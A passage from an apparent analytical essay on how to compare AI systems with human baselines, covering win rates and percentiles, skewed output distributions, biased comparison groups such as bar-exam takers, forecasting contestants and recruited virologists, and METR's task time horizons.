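| Share of variance from lasting differences | Win rate at the 90th percentile | Win rate at the 99th percentile | Percentile implied by a 74% win rate |
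|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 67% | 78% | 97th |
| 0.5 | 77% | 91% | 87th |
| 0.8 | 85% | 97% | 78th |
| 1.0 | 90% | 99% | 74th |

The win rate equals the percentile only in the last row, where each worker's performance never varies. If s were 0.1, a 74% win rate would imply a percentile above the 99th.

Real shares seem to differ a lot between kinds of work. The share was 0.19 in the Navy's test for machinist's mates. *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), by a researcher at the Software Engineering Institute, reports that about half of the variation in the effort needed to develop a program was between programmers, and the other half was each programmer's own day-to-day variation. Programmers were seldom consistently the best or the worst. The study measured effort, so the share might be different if judges compared finished programs.

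The assumption that the system is as variable as a worker is also doubtful. With s at 0.2, a 74% win rate would imply the 92nd percentile if the system's quality never varied from task to task, and the 99th if its variance were twice a worker's. A more variable system needs a higher lasting level to achieve the same win rate, because it loses more of the comparisons that its lasting level would otherwise win. Judges' random mistakes also pull the win rate towards 50%, so the evaluator has to allow for them before using the formula.

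Ties can distort the percentile as much. Suppose a system wins 40% of comparisons, loses 40% and ties in 20%. Counting each tie as half a win gives 50%, which puts the system level with the median worker. If someone instead puts a reported "wins or ties" rate of 60% into the formula with s at 0.2, the system appears to be at the 78th percentile.

An evaluator must measure s to convert a win rate into a percentile. This requires several workers to each do several of the same tasks, so that the evaluator can separate differences in skill between workers from variation in each worker's own performance. A benchmark with only one person's work for each task lacks the data to measure s, however many tasks it has.

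Elo ratings, which began in chess and now rank AI models by users' preferences, have the same limitation. They turn head-to-head results into a number, and the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one side beats the other. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the formula:

chance that A wins = 1 / [1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400)]

A system rated 180 points above the average worker beats that worker about 74% of the time. If workers' ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 points, the system is at the 96th percentile of workers, but if the standard deviation is 200, it is at the 82nd. A league table that contains only AI models doesn't show how much workers' ratings vary, so a model's rise in the table doesn't reveal where it ranks among people.

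### How much more a high-ranking worker produces

A percentile gives the share of workers a system outperforms, but not by how much. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990) pooled studies that had counted or measured workers' output, and found that output varies more between workers in more complex jobs. According to Schmidt and Hunter, the standard deviation of workers' output averaged 19% of typical output in unskilled and semi-skilled jobs, 32% in skilled work, and 48% in managerial and professional jobs. The table below shows what these figures imply if output is normally distributed.

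| Level of work | Standard deviation | Output at the 90th percentile | Output at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled and semi-skilled | 19% | 24% above average | 44% above average |
| Skilled | 32% | 41% above average | 74% above average |
| Managerial and professional | 48% | 62% above average | 112% above average |

The last row can't be quite right, because a normal curve with a standard deviation of 48% would have nearly 2% of professionals producing less than nothing. Daniel and Todd's review of research on high achievers, *How much does performance differ between people?*, notes that Hunter and colleagues themselves found that output in the most complex jobs did not look normally distributed. A lognormal curve, which can't go below zero and has a longer upper tail, is a plausible alternative. With the same mean and standard deviation, it puts the 90th-percentile professional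 62% above average, like the normal curve, but the 99th-percentile one 160% above instead of 112%.

Some psychologists think the upper tail is far longer than that. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) covered 198 samples totalling 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. It tested whether each group's achievements better fitted a normal curve or a power law, in which a few people account for a very large share of the total. The power law fitted better in all 54 academic fields, all 42 samples of entertainers and 31 of the 42 samples of politicians.

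The researchers found far more star performers than a normal curve predicts. Among 25,006 authors in agricultural science, the curve predicts about 35 with ten or more articles in the field's top journals over nine and a half years, but 460 had that many. Among 3,313 people nominated for a Grammy, it predicts five with more than ten nominations, but there were 64. The researchers left out supervisors' ratings because companies often tell managers to spread their scores along a bell curve, which makes the scores look normally distributed however the staff perform.

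Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that many of these extreme results come from how the researchers measured performance. They set out seven conditions a measure must meet before it can be used to infer the shape of the distribution. For example, it should cover the full range of performers, combine many behaviours, apply to a fixed period and compare people in similar jobs. Using data from workplaces, laboratories, sport and computer simulations, they showed cases where measures that broke these conditions produced highly skewed results, while measures closer to meeting them fitted the normal curve better.

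A sample that includes only people who have succeeded at least once will be lopsided almost regardless of how ability is distributed. Several of the 2012 samples look vulnerable to this. The agricultural scientists had all published at least one article in a top journal, so everyone who tried and failed is missing. That sample also mixes full-time researchers with people who helped on one project. The sample of US Representatives counts how often each was elected, so it leaves out candidates who never won.

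But the objection is stronger for ordinary jobs than for results that build on themselves. A scientist with a famous paper gets more funding and better students, which lead to more famous papers. If an employer cares about the papers, the long tail is real even if the scientists' talents are spread quite evenly. Daniel and Todd give little weight to this group of psychology papers because they doubt the statistical methods. They prefer to look at the share of the total that comes from the top 1% of people. Among scientists with long careers, the top 1% write about 4% of the papers, and the most cited 1% receive about 7% of the citations. Among companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the top 1% account for over 80% of the value.

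For medium-complexity jobs such as cook, Daniel and Todd put the top 1%'s share of output at 3.7%, and conclude that a normal distribution can be nearly as unequal as the one for scientific papers. That figure appears to be double what it should be, since a normal curve with a standard deviation of 32% of the mean gives the top 1% about 1.9% of output. The difference between cooks and scientists is therefore larger than they suggest. Programmers may differ from both, since most of the differences in the Software Engineering Institute's data came from a few very poor performances rather than a few outstanding ones.

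This dispute affects a percentile read off a fitted curve, as in the detective study, and any attempt to convert a percentile into an amount of work. It doesn't affect a percentile that comes from counting how many people a system beat, because the order of the scores stays the same however they are spread.

### Why equal steps in percentile are unequal steps in output

More workers perform near the median than near the extremes, so moving up a given number of percentiles takes a larger improvement near the top than near the middle. In skilled work with a standard deviation of 32% of average output, moving from the 50th percentile to the 60th adds about 8% of average output. Moving from the 80th to the 90th adds 14%, and moving from the 90th to the 99th adds 33%.

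Percentiles can make steady progress in AI look like a slowdown. A model that starts level with the median worker and gains one standard deviation with each release goes from the 50th percentile to the 84th, the 98th and then the 99.9th. The gains are 34, 14 and 2 percentile points, although each release improved by the same amount. Averaging percentiles causes a similar distortion. If a system is at the 50th percentile on one task and the 99.9th on another, its average percentile is 75, but its average z-score corresponds to the 94th percentile on a single task.

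Z-scores are better for such comparisons, but Lewis argues that even their steps are equal only by assumption. IQ tests rank people and then fit the ranks to a normal curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because the test's designers decided it would. Benchmark scores have the same weakness, since the next ten points may be much harder to gain or more useful than the last ten. Lewis writes that better scores are still decent evidence that one system is better than another, but they don't show by how much.

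Output that an employer can count is easier to interpret. If a median clerk correctly processes 100 invoices a day and a 90th-percentile clerk processes 141, a manager can work out what the extra 41 are worth. But for a tax return, it may matter only whether the figures are right, so that everyone above a certain level is equally useful. A system that rises from the 60th percentile to the 95th on such a task may save the employer nothing.

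## Exam takers, contestants and recruited experts as the comparison group

A percentile among the people tested applies to a whole occupation only if the evaluator chose them at random from that occupation, which almost never happens. Most evaluators use whoever is available: exam takers, contestants, or experts who accepted an invitation. These groups can differ enough from the occupation to move a percentile by 20 points or more.

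### Four stages of selection

A human baseline depends on which workers enter and stay in an occupation, which of them researchers can recruit, how hard those recruits try on the test, and which results the researchers count.

Some people who train for an occupation fail the licensing exam, quit in their first year or lose their jobs, so those still working are probably better on average than the whole group who trained. This selection isn't a problem for a claim about current workers unless the sample was drawn before it took place, as when someone uses exam candidates to represent practising lawyers.

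Recruitment can produce a sample that is less skilled or more skilled than the occupation as a whole. A busy senior accountant may turn down a fee that someone between jobs would accept, but recruiters may also require long experience, as OpenAI did for the professionals in GDPval. A flat fee also gives participants little reason to do their best. Researchers often leave out failed or abandoned attempts, which also affects the timings that METR, an AI evaluation organisation, collects from skilled programmers.

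When a sample overrepresents the stronger members of an occupation, a system's percentile in the sample can be well below its percentile in the occupation. Suppose the sample comes entirely from the top half of the occupation, and everyone in that half is equally likely to take part. The sample's median member is then at the occupation's 75th percentile, because only a quarter of the occupation is better than her. More generally, a system at percentile q of the sample is at percentile 50 + q/2 of the occupation, so a system that is better than only 20% of the sample is better than 60% of the occupation.

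Volunteers can also be weaker than workers in the occupation. Suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, but the volunteers' mean is half a standard deviation lower. An AI that beats 90% of the volunteers scores 1.28 standard deviations above their mean. That is 0.78 standard deviations above the workers' mean, or about the workers' 78th percentile. The table below gives other cases.

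| Percentile among volunteers | Percentile in the occupation if volunteers average 0.5 standard deviations below it | The same, if they average 0.5 above it |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 31st | 69th |
| 90th | 78th | 96th |
| 99th | 97th | 99.8th |

Excluding unfinished attempts has a similar effect. If 40 bookkeepers start a long test and ten give up, a system that outscores 15 of the 30 who finish appears to be at the 50th percentile. If the ten who gave up would all have scored below the system, it is at about the 63rd percentile among all 40.

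Errors from different stages can add up or cancel. If an evaluator hires people who are half a standard deviation better than average, but boredom lowers their scores by half a standard deviation, the baseline will be roughly right by accident.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-documented case of a percentile changing with the comparison group is GPT-4's result on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. When OpenAI released the model in March 2023, it said GPT-4 had passed a simulated version of the exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Half of the exam's 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half from essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 points for multiple choice and 140 for writing. The most common pass mark is 270.

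OpenAI gave no source for the percentile, and the body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. Martínez (2024) tried to trace the number's source in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*. The researchers who ran the simulated exam had mentioned a percentile chart "from a recent exam administration" in a footnote to an early draft of their paper. The best-known such charts come from Illinois, which then had its own, similar exam. Its chart for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

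Most people take the bar exam in July, after law school, and most February candidates have already failed it at least once. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

Martínez kept GPT-4's scores fixed and changed only the people he compared it with:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Writing |
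|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from the Illinois charts. For the third, Martínez used the national average of first-time candidates on the multiple-choice half, 143.8. He assumed the same average for the written half because examiners scale the two halves to match. He then worked out the spread of total scores from New York's pass rate and fitted a normal curve.

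The last row follows from the third. Of every 100 first-time candidates, 62 scored below GPT-4, and 31 of those 62 failed. GPT-4 thus beat 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%. The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, which is the figure for a score of 300 in its conversion table. The 15th percentile for writing is probably a little too low, because Martínez assumed that everyone who passed had at least 135 points on each half. Candidates can pass with a lower essay score if they do well enough on the multiple-choice half.

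Martínez also reran the multiple-choice half and got 75.6% correct, almost exactly the original result. A bare request to answer each question lowered the score to 70.9%, and a carefully written prompt with worked examples raised it to 79.5%. Among people who passed, those two scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. He had more doubts about the writing score, because some of the original researchers, who were lawyers, had marked the essays without the official marking guides or training. They compared the essays with good sample answers whose own marks were unknown.

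The original researchers rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. His estimates depend on a normal curve and borrowed averages, so they could be several points off. But a chart based mostly on people retaking the exam is clearly wrong for a claim about lawyers, or even about ordinary candidates.

Even the last row compares GPT-4 with people on the day they passed the exam, most of them with little or no experience of practice, rather than with practising lawyers. A lawyer with 20 years in tax might do worse on the exam than she did at 26, although she is far better at her job. The exam covers general legal principles instead of the law of any one state, and it uses multiple-choice questions, which lawyers seldom face at work. Candidates sit it without books, whereas Martínez argues that GPT-4 in effect took it open-book, because it had learned from so much text.

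Licensing exams are meant only to keep out people who don't know enough to start work, so they need to separate candidates near the pass mark, not good lawyers from excellent ones. States usually publish pass rates rather than percentiles, since only the pass mark matters for a licence. "GPT-4 passed" is therefore a sounder claim than any of the percentiles. It doesn't depend on who else took the exam, and it would still be true if the essay marks were off by a fairly large amount, because the model scored 28 points above the pass mark.

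### Contests that people choose to enter

Developers often compare AI systems with entrants in online contests. On Codeforces, people solve short algorithmic puzzles against the clock and receive a rating similar to a chess player's. On Kaggle, teams spend weeks or months improving a statistical model that makes predictions from data. Both sites score large numbers of people objectively, using hidden answers or tests that make it hard to fake a good result.

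A Codeforces percentile compares a system with people who like solving programming puzzles at speed. Many of them are students, and most professional programmers never enter. The median entrant is probably well above the median programmer at such puzzles, but that is weak evidence of who is better at maintaining an old payroll system. On Kaggle, some entrants submit one quick attempt, while serious teams submit many and choose which ones count. A system in the top 10% may therefore have beaten mostly people who barely tried, and a system allowed only one submission is competing with other teams' best work.

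In forecasting tournaments, a bot's percentile can depend heavily on which entrants are counted. People and bots in the Metaculus Cup, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, estimate the probability of future events. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the platform's studies, reports that in spring 2026 a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants. It also came 33rd out of the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. That put it at about the 97th percentile of all entrants, but about the 40th percentile of the smaller group. In autumn 2025, another of the platform's bots came 23rd out of 539 entrants, and 23rd out of 42 regulars.

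Neither percentile is correct in general. The larger group includes people who answered a few questions out of curiosity, while the smaller one contains unusually dedicated people. Neither group is a sample of people who forecast for a living, such as economists or intelligence analysts.

Metaculus also compares bots with Pro Forecasters, a group it selects itself. Metaculus says it chooses them on their records over several years. It was replying to a critic who had described them as whoever did best in the last quarter, which would have meant picking people partly for luck. Each Pro has forecast at least 176 questions whose outcomes are now known, and the median Pro has forecast over 900. Metaculus estimates that every Pro has ranked in the top 0.1% of the platform's forecasters and that the median Pro is closer to the top 0.02%.

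The bots have nearly caught up with the Pros. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of leading bots trailed a team of Pros by 20 points per question on Metaculus's scale, where 0 means the teams did equally well. In spring 2026, Metaculus estimated the gap at 1.25 points on 99 shared questions, with a 95% interval from a Pro lead of 4.87 to a bot lead of 2.37. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported a gap of 0.26 points for the summer, far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935).

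The size of the Pros' lead in the spring result also depends on the measure. They did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, a clear lead by win rate, but their average lead was small because many of the bots' wins were by wider margins.

These are contests between teams, each of which combines its members' forecasts, usually by taking the median. Individual rankings are closer to a percentile. The best bot outscored one of the ten Pros in spring and six of the ten in summer. The summer result puts the best bot at the 60th percentile among Pros, with a Wilson interval from about the 31st to the 83rd. If the company's estimates of the Pros' standing are right, that bot is above the 99.9th percentile of everyone who has forecast on the platform.

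Even the 60th percentile may overstate the bot's skill, because it was the best of 274 bots in the summer tournament, and whoever finishes first in a field that large has probably been lucky. Metaculus sensibly addresses this in the team comparison by picking the bot team by results on questions that the Pros don't answer, then comparing the teams on different questions.

Bots have also risen in the rankings of open forecasting contests. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) noted that on 20 August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup. He works with Preseen, a company that enters bots in these tournaments. AI systems took the top two places when the Cup ended in September, Agence France-Presse reported the following month. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

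A comparison group can also go out of date. The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people chosen for their exceptional accuracy in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it covered the time since then with a statistical extrapolation that it admits becomes less reliable over time.

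Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that this measures improving machines against a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is a good one because people now forecast with AI too. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, improved accuracy by 24% to 28%. Superforecasters tested today with their usual tools might do better than they did in 2024. The Metaculus results also show near-parity, and they don't have this weakness because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

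### The virologists

Evaluators who can't find a suitable exam or contest have to recruit experts. The most quoted example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory work with viruses. AI developers use it to judge whether a model could help someone misuse biology.

Götting and colleagues (2025), who introduced the test, gave each of 36 expert virologists questions from their own specialities and let them use the internet. The experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the experts on the questions each had answered.

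Tailoring the questions to each expert's specialty makes the comparison much fairer. Virology is a broad field, and someone who grows viruses in cell cultures may know little about sequencing their genes. If every expert had answered every question, the model could have outscored them through breadth of knowledge alone.

But tailoring also changes what the 94% means. An ordinary percentile ranks everyone on the same test, whereas here the model took part in 36 small contests on different sets of questions, and the result of each depends heavily on luck. Suppose each expert answered 20 questions, and all were equally able and would get 22% right in the long run, while the model would get 44% right. With independent errors, the model would outscore about 91% of them and tie with another 4%, which is close to the published result. The experts who beat it would have done so by chance, and on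 a long enough test it would beat them all. Real experts do differ in ability, so some of those who won may have been better than the model, but the published percentage can't distinguish them from those who were lucky.

The margin of error is also fairly wide. Beating 94% of 36 people means beating 34 of them, which gives a Wilson interval from about the 82nd percentile to the 98th. That interval treats the 36 as a random sample of virologists, but they were people who agreed to take part.

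The scoring exaggerates the gap between the model and the experts, though it doesn't necessarily change which ranks higher. An answer counts only if it selects every correct statement on a list and no incorrect ones. If each question has five statements, someone who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time gets 24% of the questions right, and someone who manages 85% gets 44%. A modest advantage in knowledge could therefore nearly double the score.

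Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, found that OpenAI's report on o3 had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. On that version, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. On the recommended version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The virologists had taken the recommended version, so comparing their 22% with o3's 59% would overstate the model's lead by 15 percentage points.

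Developers still use the virologists' answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, tested the Beam model on only the 107 questions that need no images, out of 279 in the current set. It gives the experts' accuracy on the same questions, 21.1%, which is good practice. But the subset includes fewer answers from each expert, so the share of experts whom a model beats would be even noisier. It also doesn't test the ability to read images, such as photographs of failed experiments, which is part of a virologist's work.

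### How little most reports reveal

A reader can adjust for a biased sample only if the evaluator describes it. In the *HumanVQA* audit, 28 of the 49 vision-language reports with a human baseline didn't give the number of people behind the score, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for them. Only one report gave the resolution of the screen on which people saw the images.

The same researchers tested whether such details matter by showing people 960 images with questions from ten benchmarks. People got 67% right when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81% right when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the first score and six beat the second.

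Published human scores can be hard to reproduce, even under generous conditions. On V\*, a benchmark that involves finding small details in large images, the published human score is about 99%. When researchers tried to reproduce it, people scored 61% at best, even with only two choices per question, which makes guessing easier. The researchers used only a sample of the questions, and people couldn't zoom in, which probably explains part of the gap. The researchers also note that missing documentation doesn't prove a baseline was bad, since the original testers may have done everything well and not written it down.

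The *STREAM (ChemBio)* reporting standard would fix much of this. It calls for evaluators to report basic facts about participants and time limits, anything about recruitment that could bias the sample, how they motivated participants, how long participants actually spent, and any differences between the human and AI tests. It also calls for a margin of error on the human scores.

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports, which predate the standard, because they were among the most detailed available. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report satisfied the criterion fully or partly, but no report met the other seven. All three companies had used some version of the virology test. Google's report gave confidence intervals for the model's score but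 no human score, and the other two gave a human score but no confidence intervals.

A well-reported sample can still be unrepresentative. STREAM includes an invented description of a baseline as a model for others. In it, 15 biologists are recruited through a company's existing network, referrals from other participants and direct invitations to authors, and 13 of them work in the United States. These details are useful because they show readers that the result shouldn't be called a percentile among the world's biologists. The standard's criteria for baselines also don't explicitly include how many people declined or dropped out, which readers most need to know to judge selection.

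### Getting a better comparison group

The most direct remedy is probability sampling, in which the evaluator invites people at random from a list of everyone in the occupation, such as a state's register of licensed accountants. This works best for licensed occupations, since nobody keeps a full list of programmers or copywriters. For those, an evaluator could pick employers at random and then pick staff at random within each one, although firms that agree to take part may be unusual too.

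Refusals can undo the benefit of inviting people at random. Suppose an evaluator invites 400 accountants at random, 40 take the test, and a system beats 36 of them. Its percentile among all 400 would be 99 if it would have beaten everyone who declined, and 9 if it would have beaten none of them. Neither extreme is likely, but the data alone can't rule out any value in between. If 320 people had taken part and the system had beaten 288 of them, the limits would be 72 and 92. Persuading reluctant people to take part is therefore often a better use of money than inviting more people.

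A cheaper option is to reweight the sample, counting each worker from an underrepresented group more heavily. Suppose half of an occupation has more than ten years' experience, but only 10 of 40 participants do. A system beats 27 of the 30 less experienced participants and 6 of the 10 more experienced ones, so its raw percentile is 82.5. Giving each group half of the weight lowers it to 75, the average of 90 and 60. The uneven weights also make the estimate less precise, because the 40 participants provide about as much information as 30 equally weighted ones.

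Weights can correct only for traits that the evaluator has measured in the participants and also knows for the whole occupation. Evaluators usually have this information for experience, type of employer and region, but not for enthusiasm or skill at the job. If the workers who accept a day of testing are better than colleagues with the same experience, the weighted percentile will be wrong by about as much as the unweighted one.

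A short anchor test can measure that difference. Far more people will agree to 20 minutes of questions than to a full day of work samples. The evaluator gives the short test to several hundred workers, chosen as randomly as possible, and also to the 40 who take the long one. If the 40 average half a standard deviation below the wider group on the short test, they are probably weaker than the occupation as a whole, and the evaluator has a rough idea of how much.

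The size of the correction depends on how closely the two tests are correlated. If the full gap of 0.5 standard deviations carries over to the long test, a system that beats 90% of the 40 participants is at about the 78th percentile of the occupation, as in the earlier example. If the tests correlate at only 0.6 and the participants differ from the rest of the occupation only in what the short test measures, the expected gap on the long test is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3 standard deviations, and the system is at about the 84th percentile. Reporting both figures would be honest. The AI system's own score on the anchor test can't help with this correction, because the correlation was measured in people and may not hold for the system.

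This seems the most worthwhile of the available remedies, because it tests for the bias that reweighting has to assume is absent. It still needs a wide, reasonably representative sample, and both groups must take the short test under the same conditions and with similar motivation.

Incentive pay is meant to make participants try harder. In STREAM's invented example, experts earn $200 an hour, plus a bonus of $50 to $200 for scoring above certain thresholds. Rewarding quality is safer than rewarding speed, which encourages careless work. A prize for only the top few can also distort results, because people far behind may gamble on extreme answers. Higher pay may attract better workers, so evaluators who raise it should recheck who has signed up. Strong incentives also move the baseline further from how people perform on an ordinary workday.

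Reporting every attempt takes almost no effort. Medical journals expect clinical trials to account for each patient who enrolled, and an evaluator can likewise report how many workers she invited, how many started, how many quit and at what point, and whose results she excluded and why. Readers can then work out how much the missing workers could change the percentile. The evaluator should report the AI system's runs in the same way, including those that crashed or ran out of time.

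An evaluator who can't get a better sample can avoid most of this problem by reporting a count instead of a percentile. For example, "o3 outscored 34 of the 36 virologists who took part, each on questions from their own field" implies nothing about virologists who weren't tested, unlike "o3 is at the 94th percentile of virologists".

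## Timed attempts by human professionals

METR, the evaluation organisation, compares AI systems with people by time instead of by score. It pays skilled professionals to do timed software tasks, then works out each AI system's time horizon, which is the task length at which the system fails half the time. An eight-hour horizon does not show that a system can do a professional's full day of work, partly because the professionals themselves failed in nearly half of their attempts, excluding the shortest tasks.

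### How METR calculates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from three sets. The 66 shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take people between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take from one minute to about 30 hours. One, which takes 56 minutes, is to work out from examples how to convert data between two formats and then write a program that does it. The remaining seven are from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems designed to take an expert about eight hours each. A program scores every task, and the researchers set a pass mark where the score is continuous.

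METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. Using the geometric mean keeps one very slow person from dominating the result.

The AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to its successes and failures:

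chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is one-half), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks roughly a fifth as long as their 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that value, a system with a one-hour 50% horizon succeeds 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks and 20% of the time on five-hour tasks.

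An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. This differs from how long the system can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates can also differ among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

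### The testers and what they knew

METR's testers work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, have about five years of relevant experience on average, and mostly attended universities in the world's top 100. They are probably stronger than a random sample of programmers, though METR thinks top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster.

Professionals in timed attempts lack context. They see the code for the first time, while an employee who maintains it remembers its past bugs and knows which shortcuts her colleagues will accept. Kwa and colleagues compared the two groups on a small set of real fixes to METR's own software and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. A task that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. METR recommends reading its task lengths as the time a new hire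 or freelancer would need. This is sensible, but it makes the time horizon a poor guide to whether AI could replace someone who has run the same system for years.

Testers on the RE-Bench tasks could also use language models, according to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a similar analysis of a different benchmark. This help would lower the measured time horizons, because a task counts as shorter when people finish it faster.

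### What happens to the failures

The 2025 paper used 558 human attempts from HCAST and RE-Bench, of which 286 (51%) succeeded. On the shortest tasks, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times only. Suppose four programmers try a task. One finishes in an hour, another in four hours, and two give up after six. The task's length would be two hours, even though half of the programmers didn't finish it.

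In January 2026, one of the method's main developers at METR defended this choice in a list of the method's limitations, saying that testers often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. He also described the alternative, survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial and all they know is that each has survived at least that long. In the same way, if a programmer gives up after six hours, the task would take her more than six hours. Counting failures this way would raise METR's estimates of how long its tasks take.

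It would also make AI look better. If a system succeeds half the time on tasks labelled "two hours" and those tasks actually take people three, its horizon is three hours. In November, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated the size of this effect in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%, so a published horizon of ten hours would become roughly 13 to 15.

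The doubling time of the best horizon changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task is 40% longer than METR thought, every system's horizon rises by 40%, and the pace of growth stays the same. Only a percentage error that varies with task length can change the pace. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger testers may have done the harder tasks, which the public data can't rule out. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical tester. Because the newest models' horizons depend most on long tasks, progress would have been faster than the published trend.

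### How much the hours can be trusted

The exact figures have other problems besides dropped failures. In the January note, METR's researcher gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to more than 20. He wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would lengthen human times by about 25%. He also warned that a 50% horizon doesn't show which tasks an employer can hand over to AI, since some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

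Human times are noisy too. A March 2026 analysis by METR estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. For tasks without usable human times, METR relies on informed guesses, 80% of which it estimated fall within a factor of four. These errors don't average out among the tasks with the longest recorded times, which are partly those where the testers were unusually slow or the guess was too high. As a result, the strongest models get credit for longer tasks than they completed. One correction for this lowers their time horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

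If both corrections are about right, they nearly cancel. Raising a horizon by 28% to 47% for the missing failures and then cutting it by 30% for noise leaves it between 10% lower and 3% higher than the original. This would be a coincidence and can't be relied on.

The choice of tasks probably matters more than either correction. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at just under 12 hours, but leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate to seven hours and 11 minutes, mainly because this removed RE-Bench, on which the model did very well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour figure. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the figure literally, because there were few very long tasks and their human times were more often guesses. She still concluded that her forecast for 2026, made less than two months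 earlier, had been much too conservative.

The steady trend also describes the past better than it predicts the future. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four different growth curves to the same data. The curves matched the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Whether long tasks are hard tasks

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, which isn't obvious. Copying 500 figures by hand takes a person all afternoon because it is tedious, while an expert may spot the flaw in a proof in ten minutes because she has spent years learning how.

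Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined the link between how long tasks take humans and how hard they are for AI, using METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. In their statistical model, a task's difficulty for AI depends on human time through a flexible curve, on the family of similar tasks it belongs to, and on chance. An AI system's odds of success depend on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty.

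The time humans took on a task predicted its difficulty for AI well overall, but half-hour tasks in METR's suite are only slightly harder for AI than two-minute ones. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible model also predicted held-out results better than METR's approach did.

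This affects old models more than current ones, whose horizons are far past the flat region. But Nguyen and Fithian recommend repeating the check whenever someone adds longer tasks or moves to another kind of work, and there are reasons to expect problems in those cases. In its January note, METR reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between what a job paid and how often a model completed it. Pay should roughly reflect hours of work, and METR's researcher wrote that he still didn't know why there was no correlation.

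### Comparing success with success

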